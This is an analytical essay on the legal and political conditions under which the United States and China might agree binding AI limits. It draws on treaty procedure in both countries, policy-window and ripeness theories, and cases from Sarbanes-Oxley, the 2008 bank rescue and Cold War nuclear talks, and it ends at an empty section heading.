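# When the United States and China Could Negotiate Binding Limits on Advanced AI, and What Pre-Drafted Proposals Contribute

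## Binding limits, ripe moments and policy windows

A binding limit on advanced AI is a restriction on developing or using AI systems that international law requires a state to follow. The United States and China, home to most of the companies that train the most capable systems, have never agreed to one. Their 2026 talks produced a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but these do not restrict what either country may build. Researchers and advocates have meanwhile drafted treaties, expecting that a government alarmed by an accident or an attack will use whatever text is ready. Treaty law and two political science theories about when governments act help assess that expectation.

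### What makes a commitment binding

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), written for the US Congress, explains that American usage reserves the word for agreements the Senate has approved. An agreement can bind the United States under international law with or without that approval. A non-binding political commitment creates no legal duty, though a government that breaks one may lose trust. Mulligan's example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 states made promises about borders and human rights. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both signed, is a political commitment about AI that acknowledges serious risks but does not oblige anyone to stop anything.

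Whether an agreement is legally binding depends largely on its wording. The State Department presumes that an agreement is binding unless the text expressly provides otherwise or the negotiating record clearly shows a different intent, so a drafter can make an otherwise binding agreement nonbinding by adding one clause. The department also considers the form of the document and the precision of its terms.

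A hotline agreement also differs from a limit because, even if it is fully binding, it only requires the two governments to keep a line open. Both can honour it while training whatever systems they like.

Congress can override an earlier treaty within the United States by passing a statute, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. The United States would still be in breach of its obligation to the other country, and American courts try hard to read the statute and the treaty as compatible. A binding commitment therefore makes leaving harder but not impossible. American courts also cannot enforce many treaty provisions until Congress passes a law to implement them. Because private companies do most AI training, a treaty cap on training could bind the United States while leaving a company in California legally free to exceed it until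 Congress passed such a law.

### Ratification in Washington

The best-known American route is the treaty proper, which the president negotiates, two-thirds of the Senate must approve, and the president then ratifies. Senators may attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify. They may also amend the text, and the other country must then agree to the changes. A treaty that both governments have settled can therefore still fail in the Senate or because of its amendments.

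A congressional-executive agreement, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, needs both houses of Congress to pass ordinary legislation. Congress can vote after the president has signed, or it can authorise a class of agreements in advance, as it did for data-sharing agreements with certain foreign countries in the CLOUD Act of 2018. Advance authorisation deserves more attention in discussions of preparedness because it completes the slowest American step before the crisis.

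The president can also conclude a sole executive agreement under his own constitutional powers, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. This route is quick but legally the weakest. Mulligan finds it uncertain whether courts would give such an agreement effect when the president's authority is unclear and Congress objects. Commentators estimate that executive agreements of all types make up more than 90% of U.S. international agreements.

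Arms control is harder to do without a treaty. A 1961 statute, since amended, generally bars the executive from binding the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments unless a treaty or further legislation permits it. The Senate went further when it approved treaties on conventional forces in 1991 and chemical weapons in 1997, declaring that it would consider agreements imposing such limits only as treaties. But Congress had already used ordinary legislation to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, a five-year stopgap that limited American and Soviet strategic weapons while the two sides negotiated a permanent agreement.

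A ban on certain autonomous weapons would plausibly count as a limit on armaments. It is much less clear whether a cap on the training of commercial models would, and an administration could argue it either way. Courts may well decline to settle the matter. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the proper form of the North American trade agreement was a political question it could not decide. The State Department's criteria for choosing the form of an agreement conflict here. The extent to which an agreement commits the whole nation favours going to the Senate, while the need for prompt conclusion would favour something faster after a shock.

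### Ratification in Beijing

The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, 1990) sets out how China concludes treaties. The Standing Committee exercises the powers of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, between its annual sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes agreements with foreign states and refers treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee decides on ratification, and the president ratifies in accordance with that decision. Ratification is required for political treaties, border treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law and any agreement whose parties have specified it. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval or a filing. Negotiators could therefore make an AI limit subject to ratification by including a clause that requires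 it.

China's treaty statute still governs how it concludes agreements. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* describes measures, in force since January 2023, that detail the State Council's role. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative programme for this year, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists no revision of the statute. It also directs legislators to refer major questions to the central leadership of the Communist Party. A ratification vote in Beijing is therefore likely to confirm a decision the leadership has already made, whereas the US Senate can reject a treaty the president supports. Once Beijing is willing, formal approval there should be faster and less likely to fail than in Washington.

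Two provisions affect treaty texts that outsiders write in advance. The foreign ministry, or another department working with it, must prepare China's draft for the State Council to approve, and any major changes made during negotiation must go back to the State Council for a new decision. A bilateral treaty must also have equally authoritative versions in Chinese and the partner's language. For Beijing, an English treaty draft from an American institute is therefore material that officials might use to prepare their own draft.

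### What a limit could restrict

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and it varies a good deal depending on what the agreement restricts.

The most discussed candidate for a binding limit is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is a legal limit set at some number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties; a treaty could use such a number as a ceiling. To verify compliance, inspectors would need to learn which chips ran, for how long and on what, from site visits, electricity use or records that the chips keep.

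Limits on chips would cap how many advanced processors a country makes, buys or gathers in one place. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. The main gaps are smuggling and undeclared data centres. Restrictions on kinds of research, such as research on systems that design their own successors, are far harder to check because the work happens in code and conversation. Monitors would depend on access to laboratories and on staff willing to report violations.

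On military uses of AI, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, which would require inspecting command systems that neither military shows to anyone. Such a promise can still be worth having if each side has its own reasons to keep it.

### Kingdon's policy window

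The American political scientist John Kingdon studied federal health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s and noticed a pattern in how subjects reached policymakers, as Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* recounts. His 1984 book built on the "garbage can" theory of organisations. That theory, set out in 1972, held that organisations contain "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer", a line quoted in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). On this view, remedies already exist when officials meet a problem, rather than being designed in response to it.

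Kingdon distinguished three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem government should address, often because of a disaster or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists circulate and revise proposals, sometimes for years. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of officials and shifts in public mood. Each stream moves at its own pace. A policy window is a period when someone can join all three, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often brief. Kingdon called people who try to join the streams policy entrepreneurs.

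The argument for drafting in advance comes straight out of this. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before policymakers start looking for one. They add that most windows close before anyone exploits them. (Chernobyl and COVID-19 show some of the reasons.)

The theory explains successes better than it predicts them. If a proposal fails, an analyst can nearly always find a stream that was missing, and if it passes, the analyst can conclude that the streams met. The theory also doesn't show how much more a finished text contributes than a good idea and a competent drafting office would. Only cases can show that, especially those in which a text was ready but the government was unwilling to act, or the government was willing but had no text.

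### Zartman's ripe moment

I. William Zartman, a scholar of negotiation, asked when parties to a conflict begin to bargain seriously. *Ripeness* (Zartman 2000) contrasts the view that the key to a settlement is the substance of the proposals with the view that it is timing. Zartman holds the second view, and argues that parties in trouble seize on proposals that have usually been "in the air for a long time" and only now look attractive.

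A moment is ripe when both sides perceive two things. The first is a mutually hurting stalemate, in which each party believes that it cannot escalate to victory and finds the deadlock painful, though not necessarily to the same degree or for the same reasons. A recent or approaching catastrophe sharpens this perception but is not necessary for it. The second is a way out. Each party senses that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one, even if nobody has identified it yet. Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, later described the stalemate as pushing the parties into talks and the way out as pulling them toward a settlement.

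In this theory, whether a party is in a hurting stalemate depends on its own perception, so a party that expects to win is not in one, even if outsiders think it is trapped.

El Salvador's civil war shows how a ripe moment can arise. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but they could not dislodge the government. Álvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, recalled that the rebels learned they could not set off a popular uprising, while the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. These lessons led both sides to negotiate. South Africa between 1990 and 1994 is closer to the situation with AI, because the parties there negotiated more out of fear of a coming catastrophe than because of losses they were already suffering.

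Some critics call the theory circular, arguing that analysts recognise ripeness only after talks have succeeded. Zartman answers that analysts can look for signs of ripeness independently of the outcome, in what leaders say about pain and deadlock. He adds that ripeness is necessary for serious negotiation but does not guarantee it. He also concedes that pain sometimes hardens a party's position, which is a more awkward problem for the theory. During the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, American pressure gave Iran further reason to resist. A government that suffers an AI disaster might likewise conclude that it urgently needs stronger AI of its own.

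Zartman also describes ripeness in the language of game theory, as a change in the parties' perception from a prisoner's dilemma to a game of chicken. Applied to two countries racing to build advanced AI, the difference lies in how each ranks the two worst outcomes:

| Rank for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Only the rival stops | Only the rival stops |
| Second | Both stop | Both stop |
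| Third | Both race | Only this country stops |
| Worst | Only this country stops | Both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a game of chicken, the worst result for both is a race that neither leaves, so each has a reason to avoid it, though each would still prefer that the other give way. A shock that led both governments to see a continued race as the worst outcome would make talks worthwhile. Both would still be tempted to cheat, so verification matters even between willing parties.

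### Two windows at once

Kingdon describes decisions within one government, while Zartman describes negotiations between two. Zartman's theory mostly treats each party as a unit, but he accepts refinements that account for its internal politics. He cites Stephen Stedman's study of the negotiations over Rhodesia, which found that a change of leader can lead a party to perceive a stalemate even though the facts have not changed, and that leaders may fear domestic rivals more than the enemy. Zartman also thinks that productive talks need a spokesman on each side who can deliver that side's compliance. An American president cannot do this if the Senate will not approve the treaty he signs.

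Together, the theories set a demanding condition for a US-China agreement. Windows must be open in Washington and Beijing at the same time, and each leadership must know that the other's is open. If each government were open to a deal in one month out of ten, to use an invented figure, and those months fell at random, both would be open in the same month about once every eight years. This is why so much of the discussion focuses on shocks, since an event that alarms both capitals opens both windows at once. An event that alarms only one may have no effect, or may persuade the other government that it is ahead.

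Signing an agreement also does not complete the process. Under China's treaty law, when the two parties' domestic procedures differ, an agreement takes effect only after both have completed them and notified each other, so the date depends on the slower legislature. A text written in advance can save weeks or months of drafting, but it cannot overcome a government's unwillingness to agree. Nor does it shorten ratification, unless Congress has authorised the agreement beforehand.

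Historical cases are the evidence for how much those saved months matter. The same three questions apply to each case: what made each side willing to agree, how long the window lasted, and what text was ready. In some cases the sides are rival states. In others a single legislature had to act, and the sides are the factions whose votes it needed.

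## How prepared texts shaped US financial law in 2002 and 2008

Congress passed two major financial laws within weeks of a shock: the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting in July 2002 and a $700 billion bank rescue in October 2008. Neither law needed a foreign government's consent, so these cases make it easier to see what preparation adds once legislators are willing to act. Preparation was further along in 2002, when a Senate committee had approved a complete accounting bill before the shock that led Congress to pass it. At the start of September 2008, the Treasury had a list of options but no bill.

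### The "Break the Glass" memo

Henry Paulson became Treasury secretary in the summer of 2006 and told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. Swagel, one of his assistant secretaries, describes this work in *The Financial Crisis* (2009). After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if banks ran short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The memo went through more than a dozen versions that spring as officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, debated it. *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018), by Jester, Nason and Norton, three other members of Paulson's staff, dates his request for options to February, before Bear Stearns fell. In April, Paulson took Swagel and Kashkari to show the plan to Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, according to Bank Director's *Break the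 Glass*. The plan was also called "Break the Glass", after a fire alarm behind a pane of glass.

The memo listed four options for the government: buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages so that fewer borrowers defaulted. The intended fund was $500 billion, at a time when economists expected American institutions to lose about $250 billion on mortgage securities.

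The Treasury could not use its plan for five months because all four options needed legislation, and Swagel saw no prospect of getting it while the economy was still growing. He thought Congress would act only when Paulson and Bernanke could tell it that collapse was imminent, which might be too late. Jester and colleagues add that if the Treasury asked and Congress refused, the refusal could itself cause the collapse.

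### Eighteen days in 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. The Fed rescued the insurer AIG a day later, and investors began pulling money out of money market funds, which savers had treated as being as safe as cash. On 17 September Treasury staff went back over their options, which Swagel calls familiar from the spring. Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for money on the 18th. On the 20th the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund to buy mortgage-related assets. (Jester and colleagues put the proposal on the 18th.)

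The Treasury had done the analysis for those three pages in advance, but it wrote the text in about three days. The spring document was a memo of options, and Swagel's timeline places the drafting of the legislation after Lehman and AIG had failed. Some advocates of preparing for AI crises cite the three pages as a text that was already written when the crisis came. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* says the Treasury had drafted them months earlier, which Swagel's account does not support.

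The proposal would have barred any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions, which caused an uproar. Swagel says the Treasury meant the proposal as a starting point, but he concedes that sending such a sparse text was a mistake. Party leaders agreed on a longer bill on 27 September. The House rejected it two days later by 228 to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8% that day. The Senate then passed an amended bill, and the House approved it on 3 October by 263 to 171. Congress had added several layers of oversight and modest limits on executive pay, and had split the money into two instalments, but it kept the authority to buy $700 billion of assets.

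Support in the House rose by 58 votes in four days. The bill had been amended, but its central provision was the same, so the market's fall probably changed more votes than the amendments did.

### From buying assets to buying shares

Share prices kept falling after the president signed the law, and within days the Treasury had put its main plan aside. There were more than 20,000 mortgage securities, each backed by its own pool of loans, and advisers warned that even small test auctions would probably wait until December. Buying shares in banks was simpler and had more effect per dollar. Jester and colleagues estimate that one dollar of new capital lets a bank lend between $8 and $12.

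The law permitted this because its definition of "troubled assets" included more than mortgages and securities based on them. It also covered any financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, judged necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had wanted broad authority because they doubted the asset plan. An analysis published by Brookings that October called the act's wording "surprisingly coy" about putting capital into banks. Swagel believes an open request to do so would have failed because no House Republican would have voted for what opponents would have called nationalisation. He insists that Paulson intended to buy assets and was not disguising another plan.

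Between 9 and 13 October, Treasury staff wrote the terms for the share purchases. The nine largest banks held close to half of American bank deposits, and their heads accepted the terms on the 13th. Paulson decided on 26 October to cancel the asset auctions.

Because of the memo, the Treasury did not have to search for options and debate them with the Fed in the middle of a panic. Buying shares in banks had been on the list since March, but nobody had settled the terms. Staff had worked on a scheme to match private investment, which became useless when private investors disappeared, and Swagel says they had barely started on the replacement by 9 October. The memo also did not anticipate the run on money market funds or how slowly the auctions would go. The $500 billion it proposed was too little, and by November even $700 billion looked insufficient.

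Political support was also fading. By 2 November, seven weeks after Lehman failed, public opinion had turned so far against the bailout that Treasury officials doubted Congress would release the second half of the money.

### The accounting bill that stalled

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act began with Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001 after admitting to false accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), by the Yale law professor Roberta Romano, follows the bill through both houses of Congress. It is the fullest history of the bill cited here, and Romano is a critic of the bill.

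The Republican House passed a bill in April 2002 by 334 to 90. The Democrats who ran the Senate wanted something stricter, and Paul Sarbanes, the chairman of the Banking Committee, took until the end of May to write a bill that all his party's members would accept. He dropped a rule on accounting for stock options because some Democrats opposed it. He then needed about another month to win over Michael Enzi, the Senate's only certified accountant and the sponsor of the rival Republican bill. In return, Enzi got a provision allowing up to two accountants on the board that would regulate the profession. The committee approved the bill by 17 to 4.

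Even then the bill looked stuck. The Senate's majority leader hoped at best for a vote after the August recess, and opponents told reporters that the political momentum from Enron had faded. On 25 June the telecommunications company WorldCom disclosed its own accounting fraud. The accounting industry's lobbying effectively stopped, and the Senate took up the bill on 8 July. President George W. Bush signed the final act on 30 July, 35 days after WorldCom's disclosure.

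Republicans came to support the Senate bill partly because elections were four months away and they feared looking soft on corporate crime. The stock market had lost more than a third of its value in a year. Business groups were also divided. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, backed the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce, which has many small firms as members, opposed it.

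Most of the act existed on paper before WorldCom's disclosure:

| Provision | Text before WorldCom | What happened in July 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator for auditors | In the House bill, which left its structure to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in the Senate committee's bill, which set out the structure | The Senate version prevailed |
| Limits on auditors selling other services to their clients | An SEC proposal of 2000, a mild House version and a stricter Senate one | The stricter version became law |
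| Independent audit committees on company boards | In the Senate committee's bill; reformers had sought this since the 1980s | Became law with almost no debate |
| Executives certifying their company's accounts | In a House Democratic bill that lost by 202 to 219, then in the Senate committee's bill | Became law; a floor amendment added a criminal version |
| Ban on company loans to executives | None; both bills only required companies to disclose loans | Senator Charles Schumer added it without debate |
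| Tougher criminal penalties and more time for investors to sue | In a separate bill from the Senate Judiciary Committee | Senators attached it after a bargain over wording |

### What holding a text is worth

The plainest advantage of a prepared text is that it saves time. Suppose policy windows last six months on average and are equally likely to close in any month they are still open. The chance that a window is still open after *t* months is then exp(−*t*/6), which is about 72% after two months and 14% after twelve. On these assumptions, a government that needs two months is about five times as likely to finish in time as one that needs a year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how long such windows last.

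A prepared draft helps more when drafting accounts for more of the delay. If everything else still takes ten months, a ready text cuts the total from twelve months to ten and raises the chance of finishing before the window closes only from 14% to 19%. Real windows also don't close at a constant rate. In 2002, for example, the August recess and the November elections were known in advance.

In 2002, bargaining was the slow part, and the committee had finished it before the WorldCom scandal broke. A committee that started afterwards and took as long would have reached the floor in the autumn at the earliest, during an election campaign, although frightened senators might have bargained faster or simply passed the House bill. In 2008, having a text ready saved little writing time. Officials wrote the terms for a $250 billion investment programme in four days, so they could have produced a three-page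 proposal without much of a head start. But they would not have had a set of options that the Treasury and the Fed had already discussed.

Having a text ready also gives some control over the agenda. In July 2002, by one senator's count, 94 amendments were waiting. The Senate then voted for cloture, which limits debate and excludes amendments unrelated to the bill, and this blocked most of them. Two senators tried to restore the rule on stock options and failed. Provisions the committee had left out in June were added only if both parties agreed.

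But the House bill was also a finished text, and it had passed by a wide margin two months before the WorldCom scandal. The stricter Senate bill still displaced it. Phil Gramm, the committee's senior Republican, complained that the press had decided the bill with more mandates was the tougher one. When several drafts are available, the shock affects which one looks adequate, and the earliest or most widely supported draft may lose.

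A prepared text becomes the default, so its opponents must explain what they would do instead. Republicans who disliked the Senate bill in 2002 would have had to defend a weaker one to voters who had just lost savings. In 2008 some economists wanted to make banks' creditors swap their debt for shares. Swagel replies that this required changes to bankruptcy law, which Congress had last overhauled after years of debate. Congress instead bargained over the Treasury's plan, mostly about executive pay and the government's share of any profits. The default also gave opponents specific provisions to attack, such as the 2008 clause that barred court review.

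The two cases differ most in whose objections the drafters had dealt with. Sarbanes had negotiated with senators whose votes he needed. The Treasury had cleared its memo with the Fed but not with Congress, because it feared that asking Congress would start a panic. The House voted its bill down. A bank bailout would have been harder to pass than a crackdown on fraud in any case, so consultation may not be the only reason the outcomes differed. Still, the cases suggest that a draft gains more from agreement among the people who must approve it than from months of polishing.

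The remaining advantage is knowing what the law already allows. The memo established in the spring of 2008 that every option needed an act of Congress, and in September Paulson ruled out looking for a loophole. In 1990 a court had struck down an SEC rule on shareholder voting as outside the agency's powers, so reformers in 2002 who wanted federal rules on company boards had good reason to seek a statute.

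Already having the authority to act is even better than having a text ready. In July 2008 Paulson asked for powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, and Congress granted them in 17 days. The new law let a regulator take control of both companies without returning to Congress, and the regulator did so on 7 September, sooner than expected. Congress can similarly authorise international agreements in advance.

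These advantages helped people whom decision-makers already knew. Kashkari and Swagel worked for the Treasury secretary, who would make the request, and Sarbanes's bill drew heavily on Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman whom Democrats trusted. gabsherm notes the same pattern in other American crisis laws. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) urge governments and institutions to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks before an AI crisis. The American cases support this advice most strongly when officials, or people they already consult, prepare the frameworks.

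### Romano's objection

Romano thinks the supply of ready proposals made Sarbanes-Oxley worse. She accepts Kingdon's point that successful reforms usually recombine older ideas, but she objects that advocates used Enron's collapse to promote measures they already wanted, whether or not those measures would have prevented it. Her most extreme example is a separate law, the campaign finance reform that had stalled before Enron collapsed and passed afterward, although nobody alleged that the company's political donations had caused its failure.

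Romano examines four requirements of Sarbanes-Oxley: independent audit committees, limits on auditors' other services, the ban on executive loans and the certification of accounts. She argues that Congress ignored research available in 2002 that suggested these would do investors little good. Romano (2005), a condensed version of the article, reports that no study had linked independent audit committees to better company performance. A panel that Levitt had asked for did not find that auditors' other services compromised audits. Levitt's SEC answered that "studies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear." In the Senate debate, only 28 senators mentioned audit committees, loans or certification, nearly always in a list of the bill's merits.

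Others disputed her verdict, including Spence and Prentice (2007) in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance: How Wise Is the Received Wisdom?* Her evidence is also open to question. Studies of companies that chose independent audit committees may be weak evidence about companies that the law forces to have them. Company performance is also a poor test of a rule meant to prevent fraud, although Romano also reviews a dozen studies of audit committees and companies' financial statements. She does not assess the new regulator for auditors, the part of the act most directly concerned with failed audits.

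The loan ban, the requirement with the least preparation behind it, raises a harder problem for Romano's argument. The Banking Committee had heard testimony that companies sometimes have good reasons to lend to their executives, so it had chosen to require disclosure. Schumer's amendment replaced disclosure with a flat prohibition, days after President Bush had urged company boards to stop such loans, and the Senate accepted it without discussion. Romano's criticism of recycled proposals is strong if the alternative is careful deliberation, but in July 2002 the alternative was often a rule that somebody had thought of that week.

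She would answer that Congress should make emergency laws easier to undo. She proposes safeguards for legislation passed in a crisis, and would make the four requirements defaults that companies could reject. This is better than giving up on preparation, because a shock is likely to produce a law whether or not anyone has prepared for it.

The Treasury's 2008 plan did not fit its crisis either, but one broad clause limited the damage by letting officials change course within two weeks. Such a clause would work badly in a treaty. Congress could trust a Treasury secretary, under supervision, to decide what counted as a troubled asset, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other decide alone what a limit on AI covers.

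## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the test ban treaty of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons without such trust. Soviet leaders refused two detailed American proposals before they accepted a treaty. They refused the first, the Baruch Plan of 1946, and built their own bomb. They also refused the second, a draft treaty of August 1962 to stop most nuclear tests, but eleven months later they agreed to a treaty that kept most of its clauses. The West presented the same draft in 1962 and 1963, so the outcome must have changed mainly because of what the governments wanted.

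### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose how the world should control atomic energy. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the work on an American position. He relied on a panel of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied much of the panel's technical thinking.

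The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors in a nationally owned plant would have to judge what its owners intended. The report, published in March, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Any enrichment plant that the authority did not run would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead.

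The report did not say how to punish a state for such a seizure. The consultants expected the seizure itself to warn other countries in time to respond.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch thought an agreement without penalties was worthless. Under the UN Charter, each permanent member of the Security Council can veto enforcement action, so the Soviet Union could have blocked any penalty against itself. When Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, he proposed that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic agreement.

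Acheson disliked the change. He thought that only war could stop a great power that broke the agreement, and that other countries would decide whether to fight regardless of the voting rule. On this view, Baruch had started a quarrel over a clause with little practical value.

Baruch also specified that the control system would come first. Once it was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew about making them.

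Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-draft that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the convention taking effect. The draft kept the veto and had each government pass its own laws to punish violators, while a committee worked out methods of control.

### Why two detailed texts produced nothing

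Under Baruch's sequence, foreign officials would survey Soviet mines and factories while the United States still had the only bombs, and the Soviets would have to trust the Americans to give them up later. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would destroy its bombs, about nine in mid-1946, with no way to learn whether the Soviet Union was building any. Because only the United States had bombs to destroy, it was hard to find a sequence that divided the risk evenly.

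Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He put the project under a special committee on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The American bomb had alarmed him and made him want one too. Zartman concedes that pain can harden a side in this way. It is also doubtful that the United States was willing to agree to limits. It tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and that summer Congress passed a law that stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain.

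Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. On 30 December the UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote was not binding, because the Security Council would have had to act on the report and the Soviet Union could veto that. The commission declared a deadlock in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

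Acheson and Lilienthal's original version would probably have failed too. Gromyko attacked Baruch's removal of the veto, but even with the veto kept, an international body would have owned mines and run plants inside the Soviet Union, and Stalin would have had to stop a programme he considered vital.

### The two Western drafts of 1962

By 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and people around the world were worried about radioactive fallout from tests. The two countries and Britain had paused testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British presented two draft treaties in Geneva. One would have banned all tests, and the other would have allowed only underground tests.

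Arthur Dean, the American delegate, explained both texts to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament the next day (*Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting*, 1962). Under the comprehensive draft, a commission of fifteen members would collect data from seismic stations. When the data did not show whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion, the commission's executive officer could certify it for inspection. If the tremor was on Soviet territory, the United States or Britain could then request an inspection, up to a yearly quota. Dean was willing to let the inspectors travel in Soviet planes with Soviet pilots, and to restrict their cameras and binoculars on the way.

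The partial draft had none of this machinery. The United Nations' copy, *Draft treaty* (1962), is four pages long. Dean said the three governments could negotiate it quickly.

The Soviet delegate rejected the comprehensive draft on the day it appeared and attacked the partial one as an attempt to legalise underground testing, according to a Reuters report in New Zealand's *Press*, *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals* (1962). The next day, the Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, said it was impossible to accept any treaty that permitted underground explosions. Joseph Godber, for Britain, replied that banning the other three kinds of test would not change the legal position of underground tests, and that negotiators could still seek a ban on those.

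### Why the comprehensive ban failed

Kuznetsov argued that inspection was unnecessary because stations in various countries had recorded every nuclear test so far, including those underground. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he would not have counted a test that no station recorded. Godber answered that stations might detect an underground explosion without being able to identify it. Dean added that a fairly large explosion in loose gravel or soil could produce a signal too faint to detect.

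By then the dispute was over a small number of inspection visits. Godber put the Western demand at "a double handful at most" each year. According to the IAEA, the UN-affiliated nuclear agency, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that he might accept two or three. He believed Dean had told Kuznetsov that two to four would be enough, but Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten. The Americans later lowered their demand to seven, and the talks stalled there.

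As an illustration with invented figures, suppose the stations recorded 70 unexplained tremors on Soviet territory in a year, and five were secret tests. If inspectors picked tremors at random and always recognised a test site, seven visits would have a 42% chance of catching at least one test, and three visits a 20% chance. Neither number of visits would make detection close to certain, so the two sides were bargaining over how much risk of being caught would deter cheating.

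Khrushchev's deeper objection was to foreigners looking around his country. When the American ambassador discussed inspection with him in July 1962, Khrushchev kept bringing up the U-2, an American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down two years earlier, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversation. A year later he withdrew even the offer of two or three visits. Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* reports that Khrushchev compared Western inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and not the bacon in the room. The Americans had offered safeguards against spying, but these could not help much because Khrushchev did not believe the assurances behind them.

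Tests in the air were easier to detect from abroad than underground tests, because the wind carries their debris across borders. American aircraft had discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust over the North Pacific. Each side could therefore check a ban that left out underground tests with equipment it already used outside the other's territory. Neither had to admit inspectors, so they no longer had to agree on how many inspections to allow.

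### From the missile crisis to the Moscow talks

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for about two weeks the two countries were close to war. Khrushchev then agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive, and Khrushchev broadcast his final answer on the radio to save time.

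The Cuban missile crisis fits the idea of a ripe moment, but it did not quickly lead to a treaty. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev in October 1962 promising new efforts on disarmament, as they reminded him in a later joint letter (*Telegram From the Department of State*, 1963). Yet the test ban talks deadlocked over inspections again in January 1963.

The first agreement came on 20 June 1963, when the two governments signed a memorandum setting up the hotline. It was a teleprinter link, because the crisis had exposed the danger of misunderstanding and written messages were less open to it than a telephone call. The hotline was cheap and required no inspection, but the two governments still needed eight months to agree on it.

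The test ban needed decisions from the leaders themselves. On 10 June Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that talks would begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* is a military aide's account of how this came about. Few American officials knew of either decision beforehand. At a planning meeting three days after the speech, officials spent most of their time on a separate agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Averell Harriman, who would lead the delegation, was not optimistic about the trip.

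In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, Khrushchev raised expectations by offering to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. His delegate had rejected essentially the same ban in Geneva. The memorandum says the partial ban got "considerably more serious attention" in Washington after the speech.

### What the negotiators kept and changed

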